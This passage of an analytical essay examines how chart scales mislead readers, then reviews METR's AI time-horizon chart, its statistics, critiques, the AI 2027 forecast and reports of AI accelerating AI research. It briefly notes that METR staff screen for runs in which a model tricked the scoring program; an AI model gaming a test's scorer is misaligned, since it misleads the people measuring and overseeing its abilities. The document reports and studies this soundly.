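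Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that which chart works better depends on the task. They gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented daily cases in three countries. Czech cases followed the same path as Spain's a few days later, but on the linear chart they looked more like Finland's small outbreak.

| Trial | Task | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
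|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | Compare two periods, real deaths | 84% correct | 41% correct |
| Romano and colleagues | Compare two periods, invented infection | 92% correct | 10% correct |
| Romano and colleagues | Forecast deaths a week ahead | 41% accurate | 30% accurate |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Read values and changes | 86% to 95% correct | 42% to 54% correct |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Say whose path the Czech cases will follow | 60% correct | 96% correct |
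| Hutzler and colleagues | Extend growth of 31% a day | Clear underestimates | Close to the right answer |

People clearly read linear charts better than logarithmic ones. About half of the students given the logarithmic chart thought that two equal steps up the page meant equal numbers of new cases. Computer science and language students did not differ significantly at first, but the computer science students learned more from a short lesson afterwards.

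The disagreement over forecasts probably comes from the data as well as the task, since each scale helps when it turns the actual trend into a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues used curves that were still growing nearly exponentially, which look almost straight on a logarithmic scale. By mid-April 2020, American deaths were rising by about 2,000 a day, so a straight line on a linear chart was a good forecast. The total went from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 a week later. Someone who had learned in March that cases double every three days, and applied that to deaths, would have expected almost 200,000.

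Several trials also tested whether the scale changes opinions. Ryan and Evers (2021) showed people case curves from four countries on one scale or the other, and Romano and colleagues cite that work as confirming that the scale affects policy preferences. Romano and colleagues report that in their own experiment the linear chart made people more worried about the health crisis and willing to keep businesses closed for about two weeks longer. But those differences are statistically significant only after adjusting for other answers, including how well each person understood the chart. The scale itself changed that understanding, so adjusting for it can create a difference that the random assignment did not produce. Without those adjustments, none of the five questions about worry and policy shows a significant difference between the two groups at the usual 5% level.

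This brings the result close to that of *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020). They surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 and showed each person a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about their support for staying at home and when they expected to return to work. Support was already so high, with 54% choosing the top score, that a chart could hardly have raised it. Sevi and colleagues add that people may have already made up their minds, or seen so many such charts that one more made no difference.

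### From viruses to technology

None of these experiments used a chart of technology, but the mistakes people make with logarithmic axes should also occur with technology charts, because they concern the axis, not the disease. Romano and colleagues cite earlier work in which even scientists had trouble with such charts. A reader who assumes that equal steps on the axis of Kurzweil's computing chart represent equal amounts will think that computers have improved at a steady, unremarkable pace.

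People probably underestimate exponential growth in technology too, since they do so with abstract numbers as well as with epidemics. But the experiments tested guesses made within minutes, mostly by students and online volunteers. Technology forecasters can look up past figures and calculate a doubling time, so an intuitive bias need not affect their forecasts. Their forecasts have also erred in both directions. The computer designers whom Platt consulted in 1965 expected too little, as Kurzweil would predict, while Stine and British Telecommunications expected far too much.

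In the laboratory, the correct answer continues the exponential because the experimenters built the series that way. Outside it, most exponential growth eventually slows. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers have suggested that people's habit of predicting less growth than a rising trend implies may be a sensible adaptation to this. Schonger and Sele likewise note that a logistic model may suit the long run better. The experiments therefore show that people misjudge what an exponential would do if it continued, but they can't show that anyone who doubts Kurzweil's forecasts is making that mistake.

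There is less evidence for the opposite worry, that linear charts of technology alarm or impress people too easily. The pandemic trials found no reliable effect of the scale on opinions, but people had strong views on the pandemic and saw new figures every day. Many people have no settled view on the future of computing and must wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, so a striking chart might influence them more. Participants in the experiments also had to extend the curve themselves and could underestimate its growth. Urban drew the future part of the curve in his cartoon, so his viewers only have to decide whether to believe it.

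To explain the growth of computing without exaggerating it, writers can use two remedies from laboratory studies. They can state the doubling time, and they can plot the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations per dollar. Both contain the same information as Kurzweil's chart, and a falling cost curve has no steep upturn at the present day.

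## Charts of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

Kurzweil charted the price of computing and had to assume that machine intelligence would keep pace as the price fell. Since March 2025, the best-known chart of technological acceleration has shown what AI can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, plots the time horizons of AI models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, and the points lie close to a rising straight line. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, quotes a description of the chart as "the most important chart in the world".

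The chart soon had the kind of influence that Kurzweil's once had. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give several examples in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The *New York Times* compared the chart with Moore's law. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped make climate change a political issue. The chart also encouraged people who wanted to slow AI development, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

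People use the chart to support three claims: that the trend on METR's tasks is real, that it will continue, and that it shows how much useful work AI can do. A critic can accept one and reject the others, and most published criticisms address only one or two.

### How METR makes the chart

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Its current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A program scores each attempt. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, usually from about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

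METR then gives an AI model the same instructions and some software tools, and runs it several times on every task. Staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program. They ignore how long the model takes.

The next step is to find how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t is a task's length in human time, METR assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

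and finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β describes how sharply success falls off. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length

h · (1/4)^(1/β)

which is a quarter of h if β is 1, but only a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5. METR finally plots each model's h against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

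Nguyen and Fithian point out that the estimate of h doesn't use release dates. The method therefore doesn't produce the straight line by itself. On Kurzweil's milestone chart, however, fading memory of older events could produce the line even if the pace of change had been steady.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, not to how long the AI works. Somebody who already knew the code would need less time, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

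### The measurements so far

When METR published the chart in March 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

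In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some faulty ones. After re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models, METR (2026) still found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated from the revised figures that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

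| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The last row is much less certain than the others. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and this model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. The horizon had doubled in about two months if the estimates for the two Claude Opus models were exact, but it had hardly grown if the later model's true figure was at the bottom of its range. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above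 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, which included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the update, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

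The models did worse on the new tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The *MIT Technology Review* article describes the original chart as often misinterpreted and suggests a reason for the difference. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer. It is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

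### Is the trend on METR's tasks real?

METR's own staff have published some of the most detailed criticism of the chart. A research note from March 2026 (METR, 2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had made the 50% horizons of recent models up to 20% too long. It also reports that other reasonable ways to fit the same results shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and lengthen the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

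One experiment in the note shows that, with the standard curve, strictly better results can shorten a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length.

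The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that reduction comes from a group of five tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The human completion times used to measure task length are another source of error. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks rated longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

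ErnestScribbler examined how the same uncertainty affects the doubling time. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, it changes the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by less than five months. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, though this can't be settled from METR's public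 data. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether equal steps on the vertical axis represent equal gains in ability. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks with a method from educational testing. The method estimates how difficult each task is by looking at which models solved it, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete the task.

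Difficulty for AI rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differed most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era, and some fell outside METR's margins of error. The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard approach by all twelve measures used.

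This finding changes the meaning of part of the line, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also scores each model's ability without converting difficulty into human time. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. The models' ability rose about as steadily as the chart suggests, even if "minutes of human work" is a poor unit for part of that rise.

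Together, these checks are strong evidence that models have improved exponentially on METR's tasks. The horizon of any one recent model is much less certain, so it makes little sense to argue over whether it is 8 hours or 12.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, extended METR's trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others, including Scott Alexander. The line in their chart bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. On that curve, AI would by March 2027 have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

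In one version of the forecasting model behind the scenario, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time d, then all later doublings together with it take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

With d at four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. If s is the date at which that happens, the curve is approximately

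h = C / (s − t)^6.6

where t is now the date and C is a constant. This is a much steeper relative of the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population.

Unlike an infinite population, an infinite time horizon makes sense. A system would have one if it did tasks of any length as reliably as METR's test requires. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so beyond some point extra length may add little difficulty. The horizon could then shoot up while the underlying ability grew steadily. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a small example of this effect, but they warn that the relation between length and difficulty could become either flatter or steeper for tasks longer than a day. METR's data cannot show which, because its original tasks stop at about 30 hours. *AI 2027* also gave a second reason to expect acceleration,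 which was that AI would speed up AI research.

The first measurements fell well below the *AI 2027* curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that the curve reached four hours at the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so the curve was about four times too high. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is a delay of roughly eight months. Another reader noted that AI had scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month.

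Measured by how much AI was speeding up research, events were ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on METR's study of research at Anthropic, put the speed-up there at about twofold, several months earlier than in the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The two comparisons are compatible, because AI that still failed one long task in five could help a company a great deal.

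### Will the trend continue?

Forecasts made in 2025 by extending METR's trend line have mostly been too low. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 2.7 hours a year later. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of its range was about twice the forecast.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend would bring the best horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster, so her central forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. She had worked from a measured doubling time, so her error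 came from the trend becoming steeper rather than from the intuitive mistake that psychologists find in the laboratory.

This record is better than that of most curves in the history of technological forecasting, but it covers less than two years. Jonas Moss showed in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable statistical models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data, because the data show no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

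*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on scaling reinforcement learning. AI companies used to devote only a small share of their computing power to it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once the share is large, the amount can grow only as fast as the total. In its November update, METR still found exponential growth in some abilities, which does not rule out a somewhat longer doubling time.

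AI research by AI could instead speed up progress. METR spent several months inside Anthropic and found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary, AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

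In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considered what would happen if the acceleration compounded. The simplest extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. Such a date comes from the same kind of series that made Broderick's Spike vertical, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the speed of research doubled in one year, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together would take only one more year.

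There is little evidence for such a series. METR has measured only one change in speed, from the old pace to the new one, which is not enough to predict how long the next will take. The time needed to train each new model also limits how far the intervals can shrink. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. The measured speed-up is a reason to take faster growth seriously, but it is a weak basis for predicting a date.

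### Does the chart measure useful work?

METR never presented the time horizon as a measure of everyday work. Its summary of the first results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), noted that AI could not reliably do even fairly simple office work, such as a remote assistant's. It added that capabilities were clearly growing fast "in some sense", but that their connection to real-world impact was unclear.

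The main reason is that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Each task must be self-contained, with precise instructions and an answer that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, goals that are only partly stated and knowledge of earlier events. METR reports that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the whole result. For example, code can pass every automatic test and still be too hard to maintain.

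Companies may also train their models on the same kinds of task. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the chart depended on only 14 tasks in an important range of a few hours, and that METR had publicly described what they were about. Many were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on such contests. If companies train their models more on such tasks than on other work, the line will rise faster than AI's general ability.

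METR's defenders answer that horizons have risen exponentially in other fields too, although their lengths differ greatly between fields. Nathan Witkin, who wrote "Against the METR Graph", replied in a comment at Transformer that those results are not independent evidence. In his view, the other tests share the faults of METR's, including unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans take, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, the tests could agree because of their shared faults, just as fifteen historians could agree because they all remember the twentieth century best.

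In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

A METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The gain came from people and AI working together, so the better model helped even without doing the whole job. But the pilot had only one task, and a program's running time is easy to measure, so the result doesn't show how much the newer model would help with work that requires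 judgment.

### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made the largest numerical criticism the day after METR's November update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons at 80% success with records of how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. METR's running chart had ended with a model added in May, so Naam estimated horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

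| 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| *AI 2027* curve | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Naam put the best model's horizon at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives the internal horizons he must have used, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because each compares figures for the same model. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, his estimate for the best model is also slightly above the *AI 2027* curve, which would mean benchmark results had caught up with the scenario after a slow start.

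OpenAI's data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an 18 November report on how its researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long a person would have needed. METR's formula, applied to two task lengths and two dates, gives a rough check of Naam's result. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

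| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon, separate β for each month | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon, separate β for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% horizon, same β for both months | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 4.1 times |
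| 80% horizon, same β for both months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

The check supports Naam on the length of the horizon. It puts the horizon at 80% success in October at 16 to 28 minutes, a little longer than his 12 minutes but far below the 6.6 hours that his ratio of 33 implies for the same model on METR's scale. The ratio is then 14 to 24 instead of 33.

Part of this gap comes from whose time each organisation counts. METR counts the hours of people new to the code. In a test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, this alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between two and seven times. Messier tasks and stricter standards could account for the rest. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's horizons should not be read as the length of job a company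 can hand over to AI, as METR itself had warned.

Naam also argued that progress on real work is much slower than forecast. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. The check gives much weaker support for this. If β is allowed to differ between the months, the 80% horizon hardly grows from March to October, but the 50% horizon doubles every five months. If β is held constant, both double every three and a half months, as fast as on METR's chart. In METR's tests on its own data, one β for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate β for each.

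The 80% horizon is so unstable in this calculation because it lies far outside the data. Both groups of tasks have success rates below 50%, and the formula has to extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long. METR's estimates have a milder form of the same problem. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately, so better results on very difficult tasks can lower that horizon.

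Naam lists three objections from critics of his post: Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the estimates, Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks were impossible for any agent without human help, perhaps because it lacked access to a system, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

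OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, and a single horizon doesn't show that difference. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. The intern works under human direction, while the later figures count only tasks that agents finished alone, so the announcement is consistent with agents failing most tasks of four to eight hours. The same report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If the tasks within each group became harder between March and October, the rise in success rates understates how much the agents improved.
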